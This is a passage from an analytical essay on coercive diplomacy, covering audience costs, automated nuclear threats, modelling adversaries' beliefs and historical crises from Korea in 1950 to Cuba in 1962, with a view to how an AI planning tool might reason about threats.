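Public opinion can tie leaders' hands only if the public punishes those who back down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that it would. Its survey experiments measured how people judge a leader who makes a foreign threat and then abandons it. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions, and they grew as the leader escalated further before retreating. According to *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), these costs remained high after Tomz allowed for respondents' own policy views, and respondents attributed their disapproval to the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

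These experiments show that backing down hurts a leader politically, but not that this harm would make a leader fight, because war is politically damaging too. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted that Tomz had not compared the two. If a president would lose ten points of approval by breaking a promise and fifteen by going to war, fear of losing approval would not make her fight, and a well-informed target would know it.

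Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases that should have suited the theory, with clear ultimatums or a domestic argument about national honour. They found that leaders rarely make threats they cannot back out of. Leaders prefer to warn of unspecified consequences, which lets them learn how determined the other side is before they decide what to do. Publics cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier speech, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished its leader for failing to use it. Publics cared about national honour whether or not anyone had issued a threat. The authoritarian governments that were threatened did not reason about audience costs the way the theory requires.

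The Fashoda crisis of 1898, between Britain and France on the upper Nile, shows how easily audience costs can seem to be at work. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, appeared to lock himself in by publishing his hard-line diplomatic correspondence. But the British public was already furious with the French, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Snyder and Borghard concluded that hawkish opinion had produced the commitment rather than resulted from it. In the Suez crisis of 1956, their clearest case of an ultimatum, the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a set of great-power crises and likewise found little sign that audience costs had decided them.

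Defenders of the theory reply that sensible leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so audience costs matter most in cases where no leader backs down and the costs are never observed. This reply has some merit, and it makes the theory hard to test. But Snyder and Borghard answered that a threat cannot commit a leader who runs no risk of punishment for abandoning it, and that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, so researchers can study what happened to those leaders. They also doubted that survey results carry over to politics, because a short survey text makes the broken promise obvious to respondents and news coverage may not. In other experiments, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the cost is much smaller when a president can point to new information.

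The surveys and the histories are compatible. People dislike broken threats when they notice them, and leaders are good at leaving themselves a way out. For a planner, this means that the audience cost of a threat depends on its wording, on what the public already wants and on whether the target is paying attention, so it can't be added to p as a fixed number whenever a president speaks in public.

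### Taking the decision away from people

A government could avoid relying on its public by letting a machine carry out its threat. Khrushchev made a threat of this kind in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Some governments have used standing orders for a similar purpose. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government told them to, and to treat any order to stop as false. Schelling thought such orders were mainly meant for discipline and morale but could also make resistance more believable.

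*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026; circulated in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*) argues that automation makes a threat more believable than a public pledge or a hair trigger does, because with either of those a person still has to decide to launch. A computer follows its rule however ruinous the result, unless it has been programmed to weigh the consequences. This argument applies to a fixed trigger, but an AI planner that weighs the consequences before each recommendation can advise against carrying out the threat, which is the possibility automation is supposed to remove.

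They tested the argument on 800 British citizens in September 2023. Respondents read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. A random half of respondents read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. The rest read that a computer would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

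On average, respondents who read about the automated threat rated the chance of Russian nuclear use after a NATO attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin's decision. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed British participation in the strikes, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported the strikes in both versions.

A second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024 dropped the sentences stating that a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on support for the strikes was no longer statistically significant.

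The third study surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. Because the sample was small, each of them saw both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support striking when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, so a higher average estimate of p does not explain the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or may have thought that such a threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters. The second explanation lowers v in the inequality by making backing down less humiliating. The result rests on few people, and seeing both versions may have drawn their attention to the difference between them.

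In the experiments, the target's own intelligence services also confirmed that the automated system was switched on, which a coercer would struggle to arrange in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledged that a state is highly unlikely to share the source code, and that if automation brings leverage, states have a reason to claim it falsely. They argued that the claim can still work if the target sees a reasonable chance that it is true, and that governments caught lying would find it harder to be believed later. That is plausible, but the threat's credibility then depends again on the target's estimate of how often bluffers make the same claim.

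### Stopping once the target complies

The first study also bears on assurance. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed out, and automation raised that estimate by more than 13 points. The question about a NATO attack roughly measures p, and the question about mistakes roughly measures q. Both estimates rose by about the same amount, so the difference between them did not grow, and according to the inequality, automation should have given Russia no advantage.

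Opposition to the strikes still rose. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may push the target to back down. This could happen if people respond to danger in general or expect the machine to be more accident-prone during a war. But the threat did not include a promise to switch the system off, so Britain would have been exposed to the same machine even if it stayed out of Estonia. The MPs, who would make the decision, did not rate accidents significantly more likely under automation, which makes fear of an accident a weaker explanation in their case.

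Suppose, in a conventional conflict, the coercer gives a strike system one rule, to attack at noon on 30 June unless the brigade is behind the river. Nobody can override it, so p rises to 0.95. But the system still has to recognize a withdrawal, and it may mistake engineers clearing mines for a garrison, or a column heading for the river for one massing to attack. If the neighbour puts the chance of such a mistake, q, at 0.3, withdrawing spares it 65 and it withdraws. At 0.6, withdrawing spares it only 35 and it stays, though it is almost certain that the strikes will come. Automation therefore helps whenever it raises p by more than it raises q, and a very believable threat can still work despite a fair amount of error. It may fail after the first strike on a retreating column, which would give the neighbour good reason to raise its estimate of q sharply.

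The coercer needs a commitment that binds it to carry out the threat if the target refuses and releases it if the target complies. The Berlin garrison's location came close to providing this, since the garrison posed little danger to a Soviet army that stayed on its own side of the line. The Greek commander Xenophon, another of Schelling's examples, placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack, but when he had to charge a hill, he left the defenders a way to escape.

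Compellence can't rely on geography in this way, because the brigade is already in the valley and someone has to judge whether it is leaving. A person who can halt the strikes for a real withdrawal can also halt them for a partial one, or for an offer of talks, so the neighbour will expect to be able to influence that person. Removing the person leaves the Norwegian problem, in which a genuine order to cease fire looks the same as a forged one. The coercer could let a neutral monitor certify the withdrawal and give only the monitor the power to stop the strikes. That would make the threat more credible, but the neighbour would still have to believe that the coercer's engineers, who built the system, had left themselves no way to turn it off.

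## Modelling the adversary, and how signals have been misread

In a real crisis, the coercer does not know p, q, H or v. It can only watch what the neighbour does and try to infer why.

When the neighbour refuses to withdraw its brigade, the planner learns only that (p − q) × H was no greater than v. There are several possible explanations, and each calls for a different next move. The neighbour may value the valley highly, which makes v large, and then the coercer should ask for less. It may doubt the threat, which makes p small, and then the coercer should show that it is serious. It may expect strikes whatever it does, which puts q close to p, and then it needs better assurance that it won't be struck if it withdraws. Or it may be able to bear the damage, which makes H small, because the coercer has threatened things its leaders can do without. In that case the coercer needs a different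 threat.

Suppose the planner might be facing either of two governments. The sceptical one doubts that the coercer will strike. The fatalistic one is nearly sure that the strikes will come and thinks they would probably continue after a withdrawal. H is 100 and v is 40 for both.

| Government | Coercer's move | p | q | Harm that compliance avoids | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Threat only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 30 | resists |
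| Sceptical | One heavy raid | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 | complies |
| Sceptical | Pause and a guarantee | 0.3 | 0.05 | 25 | resists |
| Fatalistic | Threat only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30 | resists |
| Fatalistic | One heavy raid | 0.95 | 0.8 | 15 | resists |
| Fatalistic | Pause and a guarantee | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 | complies |

Both governments refuse the first demand by the same margin. The raid persuades the sceptical government that the coercer will carry out its threats, but the fatalistic government already believed that and sees the raid as more proof that the bombing will never stop. The pause reassures the fatalistic government, but the sceptical one takes it as a loss of nerve.

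If a planner averaged the two governments, the harm that compliance avoids would be 37.5 after the raid, just under the 40 needed for compliance, and 42.5 after the pause. The planner would therefore recommend the pause and predict success, although the pause works on only one of them.

The coercer could instead carry out the raid and learn from the response. Suppose it thinks a sceptical government would give in to a raid 80 percent of the time and a fatalistic one 10 percent of the time, and initially considers the two equally likely. A second refusal then raises the chance that the government is fatalistic to 82 percent. But the raid has also made that government harder to persuade. The coercer previously had to bring q from 0.6 to below 0.5, and now has to bring it from 0.8 to below 0.55.

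Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) describes a mistake of this kind in Vietnam. American officials worked hard to make their threats credible, but the real problem was that Hanoi preferred fighting the threatened war to giving up reunification. Jervis doubted that the officials could have solved this problem even if they had noticed it. A planner can even get the sign of H wrong. Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions in a Cuban civil conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they started raiding.

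### Jervis on misperception

A planner needs initial beliefs about the adversary, and it would probably get them from intelligence analysts or their documents. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) drew on psychology experiments and diplomatic history to set out the errors he expected such people to make. He called these hypotheses because he had not measured how often each error occurs.

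The first is that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational, since nobody can interpret a fact without some theory. Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own view of Hitler just as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view happened to be better. One piece of evidence often suits several theories. Jervis compared this to looking at a ball with one eye, when a golf ball close by and a basketball further off make the same image on the retina. In 1940 the British and Norwegians saw German ships heading towards Norway and took this as confirmation that Germany was trying to break out into the Atlantic. The ships were on their way to invade Norway, but their course would at first have been the same in either case.

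People also see the other side as more unified than it is. They know how much bargaining and confusion go into their own government's decisions, but they see only the other government's final decisions, so they look for a single purpose behind them. The inequality has this error built in, because it gives the neighbour one p, one q and one v and leaves out disagreements within its cabinet.

Finally, people assume that their own intentions are obvious. Jervis thought this was especially likely after they had spent a long time on a plan, because they know which pattern to look for in their actions. For the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and Britain both tried to limit their bombing. Each knew its own reasons for the exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side knew them too. A staff that has watched a planner compare a thousand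 options will know why the bombing stopped on a Tuesday, and may forget that the neighbour doesn't.

### China's warning through India, 1950

By October 1950 United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur had defeated North Korea's invasion of the South and were preparing to cross the 38th parallel into the North. On the night of 2 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, because Beijing had no reliable direct channel to Washington. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that China cannot stand by if American troops cross. His phrase for what China would do is *yao guan*, roughly "will concern itself with it". Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours and that his own government would need eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou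 answered that this was the Americans' affair.

Zhou's warning had become more definite by the time it reached American embassies. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told them on 5 October that China would send troops to defend North Korea if US forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. In the Chinese transcript, Zhou speaks of American troops but does not explicitly exempt the South Koreans.

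Most of the influential officials still expected China to stay out of the war. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses archival records to trace their reactions week by week. The American ambassador in Moscow called the warning a ploy. The CIA thought India was biased and that Beijing no longer had any illusions about the casualties it would suffer. Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that he and President Truman had assured the Chinese of their peaceful intentions, and that a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness". These judgements rested on a theory that Moscow controlled Beijing. The Soviet Union was plainly keeping out of the war, so officials took its restraint as evidence that China would stay out too, and the number of Chinese divisions in Manchuria could do little to outweigh that evidence.

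Some officials disagreed. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". Both groups might have reasoned correctly from the same message, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the CIA put the chance of Chinese intervention at 10 percent and the China office put it at 40. Suppose both also thought that China would send such a warning 90 percent of the time if it meant to fight and 60 percent of the time if it was bluffing. After the warning, the CIA should raise its estimate to 14 percent and the China office should raise its estimate to 50.

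U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on northeast Asia at the department, thought Zhou was probably bluffing but still recommended sending only South Korean troops north, because he did not want to risk being wrong. A planner that rounded a 14 percent chance of intervention down to "China will not intervene" would have hidden from decision-makers that they had to choose whether to accept that risk.

The Americans had also misjudged what China would face if it did nothing. They thought its situation would be tolerable, with a new government in North Korea but no threat to Chinese territory. As Jervis noted, they did not grasp China's fear that the United States would threaten it after taking control of North Korea. In the inequality, that fear makes v far larger than the value of North Korea itself, and it also raises q, since China would expect harm even if it stayed out.

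Even a model that included all this would have faced a harder problem, because Mao was still undecided on the day of Zhou's warning. *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov* (Roshchin, 1950), sent by the Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Roshchin, relayed Mao's message of 2 October to Stalin, who used Filippov as a cover name. Mao wrote that China had planned to send several divisions but now thought it better to hold them back, because they were badly equipped and sending them might start an open war with America. Many of his colleagues wanted caution, and the Central Committee had yet to meet. Chinese editors later published another telegram of the same date in which Mao told Stalin that the troops would go, but historians generally think he drafted it and did not send it.

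Mao then changed course at least twice more. In a telegram of 12 October, Roshchin relayed Mao's report that he had halted the plan to cross into Korea. In a telegram of 13 October, Roshchin reported that Mao, having received answers to his questions about Soviet help and air cover, was sending nine divisions. An American spy who had read Mao's message on 2 October would have been reassured, but Zhou's threat, which went further than his government had yet decided to go, turned out to be the better forecast.

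MacArthur told Truman on 15 October that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, the river on its border with Korea. Chinese troops were crossing within four days. Ovodenko puts the force at over 300,000, while Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, which reprints an older history, counts some 80,000 by 1 November, and both figures are above MacArthur's limit.

The experience made officials warier of dismissing Chinese warnings. When Zhou issued another early in 1951, Penfield, an American diplomat in London, reported that the Foreign Office was again inclined to call it propaganda but, remembering October, worried that Zhou might mean it. Signs from the border suggested that China might take a more active part in the war in Indochina. China supplied the Viet Minh with arms and advisers but never sent divisions, so a model that had learned from Korea to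 treat Zhou's warnings as credible might have overpredicted Chinese intervention in Indochina.

### Nixon's secret nuclear alert, 1969

Zhou at least said what China objected to. In October 1969 President Nixon sent a signal without words by secretly ordering American nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. According to Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), he was testing his "madman theory" and wanted leaders in Moscow and Hanoi to believe that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. The alert had to be noticeable to Soviet intelligence but not to American newspapers.

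The actions Soviet intelligence could observe served other people's purposes as well as the president's. Officials and commanders fought some of Nixon's orders, ignored others, and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked because it suited their own services. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri conclude that many details of the alert reflected commanders' operational interests and lower-level officials' goals. A Soviet analyst who assumed that one mind had planned every movement would have mistaken some US Air Force habits for the president's intentions.

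Historians have not traced any change in Soviet or North Vietnamese policy to the alert. Moscow may have missed it, or noticed it without connecting it to Vietnam. The Soviet Union had fought border clashes with China that year, so an American alert could easily have seemed to concern China. Or Moscow may have understood the signal and judged that Nixon was bluffing. That judgement would have been sound, since Nixon had by then backed away from a large attack on North Vietnam that his staff had planned for November. The lack of a response fits all three explanations, and a planner would draw a different lesson about the next alert from each.

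The US government's own records do not establish the alert's purpose either. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff received no explanation of it at the time. According to FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not give a definitive account of it decades later. To interpret the signal, a Soviet model would have needed information about which movements Nixon had ordered and which war he had in mind.

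### Able Archer, 1983

Fourteen years later, in November 1983, NATO sent a signal unintentionally when it held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used some new message formats and came at a tense time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Moscow feared these missiles could reach Soviet command posts within minutes. NATO regarded the exercise as routine and saw little reason to consider how it looked to the Soviet Union.

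Soviet intelligence had been searching for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, in an operation called RYaN. Officers abroad had to report details such as lights burning late in defence ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as grounds for alarm. An automated system could easily create the same feedback loop if its operators rewarded it for finding warnings.

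How alarmed the Soviet leaders were is still disputed. In May 1984 the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and were exaggerating their fear for political effect. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence, concluded that they had probably felt a genuine fear of attack, and pointed to an unusual alert among Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of the former Warsaw Pact, argued in 2020 that Soviet commanders followed the exercise closely and knew it was an exercise.

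The evidence for the aircraft alert is good, but it shows only that some commanders took precautions, as they might during any large exercise near their border. It does not show what the Politburo believed. Miles's case has a similar gap, because military files can show that staff officers recognized an exercise without showing what the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, feared. The most likely reading may be that people in Moscow believed different things, which an adversary model with one value of q for "the Soviet Union" could not represent.

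The board also described a computer model that the KGB had built to compare Soviet and American power, using some 40,000 weighted items. It set American power at 100 and treated a Soviet score of 60 as safe, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The flaw in this adversary model was an assumption rather than a shortage of data. Its designers had assumed that the United States would be tempted to attack once it was strong enough, so a weak year for the Soviet economy raised the model's estimate of the danger of an American attack, regardless of American intentions.

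### Iraq's ambiguity before 2003

The US government demanded that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and prove that it had done so. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned stocks in 1991, without inspectors present or proper records. In December 2002 it declared that it had no such weapons, which was largely true. But it had spent years obstructing and deceiving inspectors, and its accounts had gaps. American intelligence agencies concluded that it was still hiding weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

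Saddam Hussein had more than one audience. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had any. Captured officials said he had told colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons, but had refused to remove all doubt because Israel might then attack. If so, proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington but exposed Iraq to its neighbours. That risk belongs in v, and a planner that modelled only Washington and Baghdad would have left it out.

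Using Iraqi records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has questioned how much of Iraq's behaviour was a deliberate bluff. She put more weight on the regime's fear that confessing to past cheating would bring further punishment, and on officials who kept concealing things after their superiors told them to cooperate. The first is a high q. The second is the error Jervis described, in which outsiders mistake disorder for a plan. The bluff and her explanation may both be partly true, but they imply different remedies. A regime bluffing Iran might have responded to a security guarantee or a private inspection, while one that feared punishment for confessing would have needed an amnesty.

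American intelligence overheard Iraqi officers discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions, and Colin Powell presented this to the United Nations in February 2003 as proof of concealment. American researchers who studied captured Iraqi records after the invasion concluded that the officers had been trying to comply by clearing out leftover references. The intercept fit both explanations because Iraq would have given that order whether or not it had weapons to hide. More intercepts might have misled analysts further, since some of Saddam's own generals wrongly believed until late 2002 that Iraq still had chemical weapons, and they could have been overheard sincerely saying so.

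### What better data and computation could repair

Software can help with reports that people miss or dismiss too quickly. In 1950 MacArthur's staff rejected several accurate reports of Chinese preparations because they came from anti-communist sources. Jervis observed that people most easily fit contradictory evidence into their existing beliefs when it arrives in small pieces, since each piece is too weak to overturn those beliefs. A program can combine the pieces. If a certain kind of report is 1.3 times as likely when an adversary means to attack as when it doesn't, one such report raises a 10 percent estimate of attack only to 13 percent, but ten independent ones raise it to 60 percent. Reports that repeat the same informant aren't independent, so ten of them should count as one.

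Faster analysis would help too. Webb's circular asking embassies what they knew of Chinese intentions went out three days after the warning. A good system could have translated Zhou's words, compared them with his earlier statements and collected the embassies' answers within hours. But Ovodenko found that nearly all scholars of the case agree that Washington did not fail for lack of intelligence. Truman had authorized MacArthur on 27 September to cross the parallel, so a faster reading of the warning would have reached a government that had made up its mind.

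A planner might help more by keeping rival explanations of the adversary's behaviour under consideration. Jervis recommended that governments decide in advance what evidence would count against their theories, and that they give somebody the job of arguing the unpopular view. He thought only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to have noticed that certain ships bound for Cuba in 1962 rode high in the water, which suggested a bulky but light cargo such as missiles. The planner could test every plan against models of a sceptical neighbour, a fatalistic one and several others, and show the commander each result instead of the average. It could also look for the observation that would best distinguish between these models, such as whether the neighbour asks the mediator about guarantees or keeps moving supplies into the valley.

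More computation cannot produce more crises to learn from. If a threat has worked in five of ten comparable crises, the data are compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 81 percent, and ten comparable crises is more than a planner would usually have. In the 1930s British planners estimated the damage that German bombing would do by extrapolating from a few raids on London in the First World War, and Jervis says they were wrong by a factor of 25. Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unclear from theory. Jervis asked whether a poker player who has just been caught bluffing is more likely to be called on the next hand, because the others think he bluffs a lot, or less likely, because they think he won't dare bluff again. The same doubt applies to a government that has just backed down, and a modeller has to choose one answer before the planner can run.

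Deception becomes a bigger problem as the planner improves, at least if the target knows roughly what the planner looks for. In 1950, according to intelligence reports, Chinese soldiers crossed into Korea at night in civilian clothes, changed into North Korean uniforms and had orders to answer in Korean if captured. A system that counted Chinese units in Korea would have reported few or none. Collecting more of the same data gives the target more opportunities to plant false evidence, but it also makes a consistent lie harder to maintain.

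Sometimes the adversary has not yet made the decision that the planner is trying to predict. On 2 October 1950 China's decision on whether to intervene in Korea still depended on a Central Committee meeting, on how much help Stalin would offer and on how far north the Americans went. Even a perfect model could have given Truman only conditional odds of intervention that day, with one figure for stopping at the 38th parallel, another for sending only South Koreans across it and a third for advancing to the Yalu.

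## Choosing between an ultimatum, try-and-see and gradual pressure

A coercer that is unsure of p, q, H and v can rely on a single demand with a deadline, or it can apply a little pressure, watch the response and decide again. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, compared these approaches across several American crises. He used the term "coercive diplomacy" for threats meant to make an opponent stop or undo something, with at most a small "exemplary" use of force to show that more could follow.

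*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) examined Laos, Cuba and Vietnam, and contrasted a weak form of pressure with a strong one. The second edition (George and Simons, 1994) extended the comparison to seven cases and four forms.

### The four forms as decision rules

A full ultimatum has a specific demand, a deadline and a threat that is believable and painful enough to matter. A tacit ultimatum conveys the same three things without spelling them all out. Bombers arriving at a forward base, for instance, can show that time is short. In what George called the gradual turning of the screw, the coercer announces at the outset that the pressure will rise, then raises it in steps without setting a deadline. In try-and-see, the coercer takes one step and waits to see whether it worked before deciding on a second.

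For the brigade in the disputed valley, the rules might look like this:

| Form | First move | What the coercer watches | When pressure rises | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Demands withdrawal by noon on 30 June and threatens heavy strikes | Whether the brigade is across the river by noon | At the deadline, all at once | When the brigade has crossed |
| Tacit ultimatum | Demands withdrawal "at once" and visibly prepares heavy strikes | Whether the brigade moves before the preparations are complete | When the preparations are complete | When the brigade has crossed |
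| Gradual pressure | Announces that strikes will grow until the brigade leaves, and hits one depot | Whether the brigade moves after each step | Every week that it stays | When the brigade has crossed |
| Try-and-see | Demands withdrawal and hits one depot | Any change in the neighbour's conduct or offers | Only after a new decision | When the brigade has crossed, or the coercer gives up |

Try-and-see and gradual pressure can both begin with a raid on one depot, so they can look the same to the target. If nobody makes a further decision, however, the bombing grows only under gradual pressure. This makes gradual pressure both easier to hand to software and more dangerous.

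George also wanted the coercer to decide whether to offer the target something, from a face-saving gesture to a large concession. None of the rules in the table includes an offer.

### The conditions George thought favoured success

George and Simons identified eight conditions that favor successful coercion. Four concern the coercer, which should have a clear objective, a strong motive, firm leadership and enough support at home and abroad. Three concern the opponent, which should believe that the coercer cares more about the dispute than the opponent does, that time is short, and that refusal will bring an escalation it could not accept. The eighth is clarity about the exact terms for ending the crisis.

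They gave most weight to the opponent's three beliefs and to clear terms. All four conditions were present in Laos in 1961–62 and in Cuba in 1962, the only clear successes among their seven cases, and none of the other five clearly had more than one. However, they assessed the conditions knowing how each crisis had ended, and seven cases are too few to show which of the eight conditions mattered.

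Urgency is the most doubtful of the four. Both successes involved something close to an ultimatum, but so did two of the three clear failures. In July 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil while demanding that it leave China, and Japan's leaders chose to attack rather than give up their conquests. In January 1991 Saddam Hussein did not withdraw from Kuwait by the United Nations' deadline.

George and Simons listed four ways an ultimatum can go wrong. The target may take it for a bluff, find acceptance too humiliating, start the war itself, or accept just enough of the demand to weaken the case for punishment. In 1991, American officials feared partial acceptance so much that they made detailed plans in case Iraq withdrew only partially.

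Other researchers are less wary of ultimata. A book presented by HCSS, a Dutch research institute, uses a new dataset to dispute the assumption that ultimata are necessarily risky. According to Peter Viggo Jakobsen, a Danish scholar of coercion, the book finds that they succeed far more often than people commonly believe. But selection may distort their success rate, as it does Sechser's, so a high rate would not show that a planner should issue more of them.

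The eight conditions are useful to a planner as a checklist, but they would be hard to turn into a score that predicts outcomes. George and Simons thought that such a prediction would require measuring the size of the demand, the target's reluctance and its belief in the threat, and knowing how these combine in the case at hand. They judged this "difficult, if not impossible". They also held that skill cannot make up for missing conditions, so when conditions are missing, a planner should sometimes recommend making no threat.

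### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He spent six days considering his response in secret with a group of advisers known as the ExCom. His brother Robert Kennedy recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that the president met the Soviet foreign minister on 18 October and did not reveal what he knew.

The main choices were an air strike on the missiles and a naval blockade. The strike was brute force and could easily have started a war. The blockade could keep new missiles out but could not remove the ones already there, and it gave the Soviet crews time to finish their work. Kennedy still chose the blockade, and he kept his demand small. He asked for the missiles to be removed but not for an end to Soviet influence in Cuba, a demand George thought would have made Moscow much more determined to resist.

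Kennedy announced the blockade on Monday 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but he set no deadline, so his approach to the missiles already there was try-and-see.

For ships already on their way to Cuba, the blockade was closer to a tacit ultimatum. When it took effect on Wednesday, Khrushchev could find out whether Kennedy was bluffing only by sending a ship with missiles through the line, and the deadline was the hour when the ship would reach it. Several ships stopped or turned back. The American navy had been harassing Soviet submarines, which may have made the threat more believable, but George conceded that the ships might have turned back without the harassment.

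By Thursday the limits of the blockade were clear. According to an intelligence note from that day, reprinted in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, ships were still turning away, but Moscow wanted the blockade lifted while the missiles stayed.

On Friday American intelligence counted at least 30 medium-range missiles in Cuba (there were 42) and reported that work on the sites was continuing fast. Kennedy ordered more low-level flights and had officials prepare to add fuel to the list of banned cargoes. That afternoon Aleksander Fomin of the Soviet embassy asked an American journalist, John Scali, to find out whether Washington would promise not to invade Cuba if the missiles left under United Nations inspection. A letter from Khrushchev that evening suggested much the same deal. Until then Kennedy had discouraged his advisers from discussing what he might concede.

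Saturday was the most dangerous day. In a second, public letter, Khrushchev demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show Kennedy's advisers wondering which letter was the real offer. Then a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's contingency plans called for a strike on an air-defence site in reply, but he did not order one. He wrote to Khrushchev accepting the bargain in the first letter, and sent his brother, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On Sunday Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba.

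Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin both wrote accounts of their Saturday meeting. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, Kennedy (1962) wrote that he wanted a commitment by the next day, and that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. He said he had called this a statement of fact, not an ultimatum. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Dobrynin (1962) described a softer message, in which the reply by Sunday was "a request, and not an ultimatum", but he also reported that Washington was prepared to bomb the bases. Both accounts contain the parts of an ultimatum, which are a demand, a time limit and a threat. Denying that it was one probably helped, because Dobrynin replied that his government would not accept ultimatums.

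Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy also differed about Turkey. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing the Jupiters, but needed four or five months and could say nothing in public because an announcement would damage NATO. Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any deal. His memorandum mentions the four or five months, but in a passage that someone crossed out by hand. Three days later Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported that the president had confirmed an "understanding" about Turkey. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, called it a "hedged promise". The Jupiters left Turkey the following April.

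George and his colleagues did not have Dobrynin's cable when they wrote in 1971, and they credited the ultimatum and the non-invasion pledge. Historians disagree about whether the Turkish promise reached Khrushchev before he decided to give in, so it is hard to say how much it added. Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet in December that on 27 October he had received reports that the United States would attack within two or three days. That supports the view that the threat worked, though he also had a reason to present his retreat as the rescue of Cuba.

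It is unclear whether Kennedy would have carried out the threat. George doubted that Kennedy would have ordered an air strike straight away, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said later that he would have recommended tightening the blockade first. Bernstein found that newly declassified documents did not settle the matter. A rule that let a planner propose threats only after people had decided to carry them out might therefore have blocked the message that ended the crisis, which is a real drawback. But Khrushchev could have refused, or stopped work on the sites without dismantling them, which George thought would have taken much of the momentum out of Kennedy's pressure.

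### What a score for pressure would have missed

Suppose a planner in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had ranked plans by how much pressure they put on Moscow. An air strike would have come first, then a blockade that included fuel, then the blockade Kennedy chose. The pledge not to invade Cuba and the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey would have added nothing to a plan's score, and might have lowered it, because both made Khrushchev's position easier.

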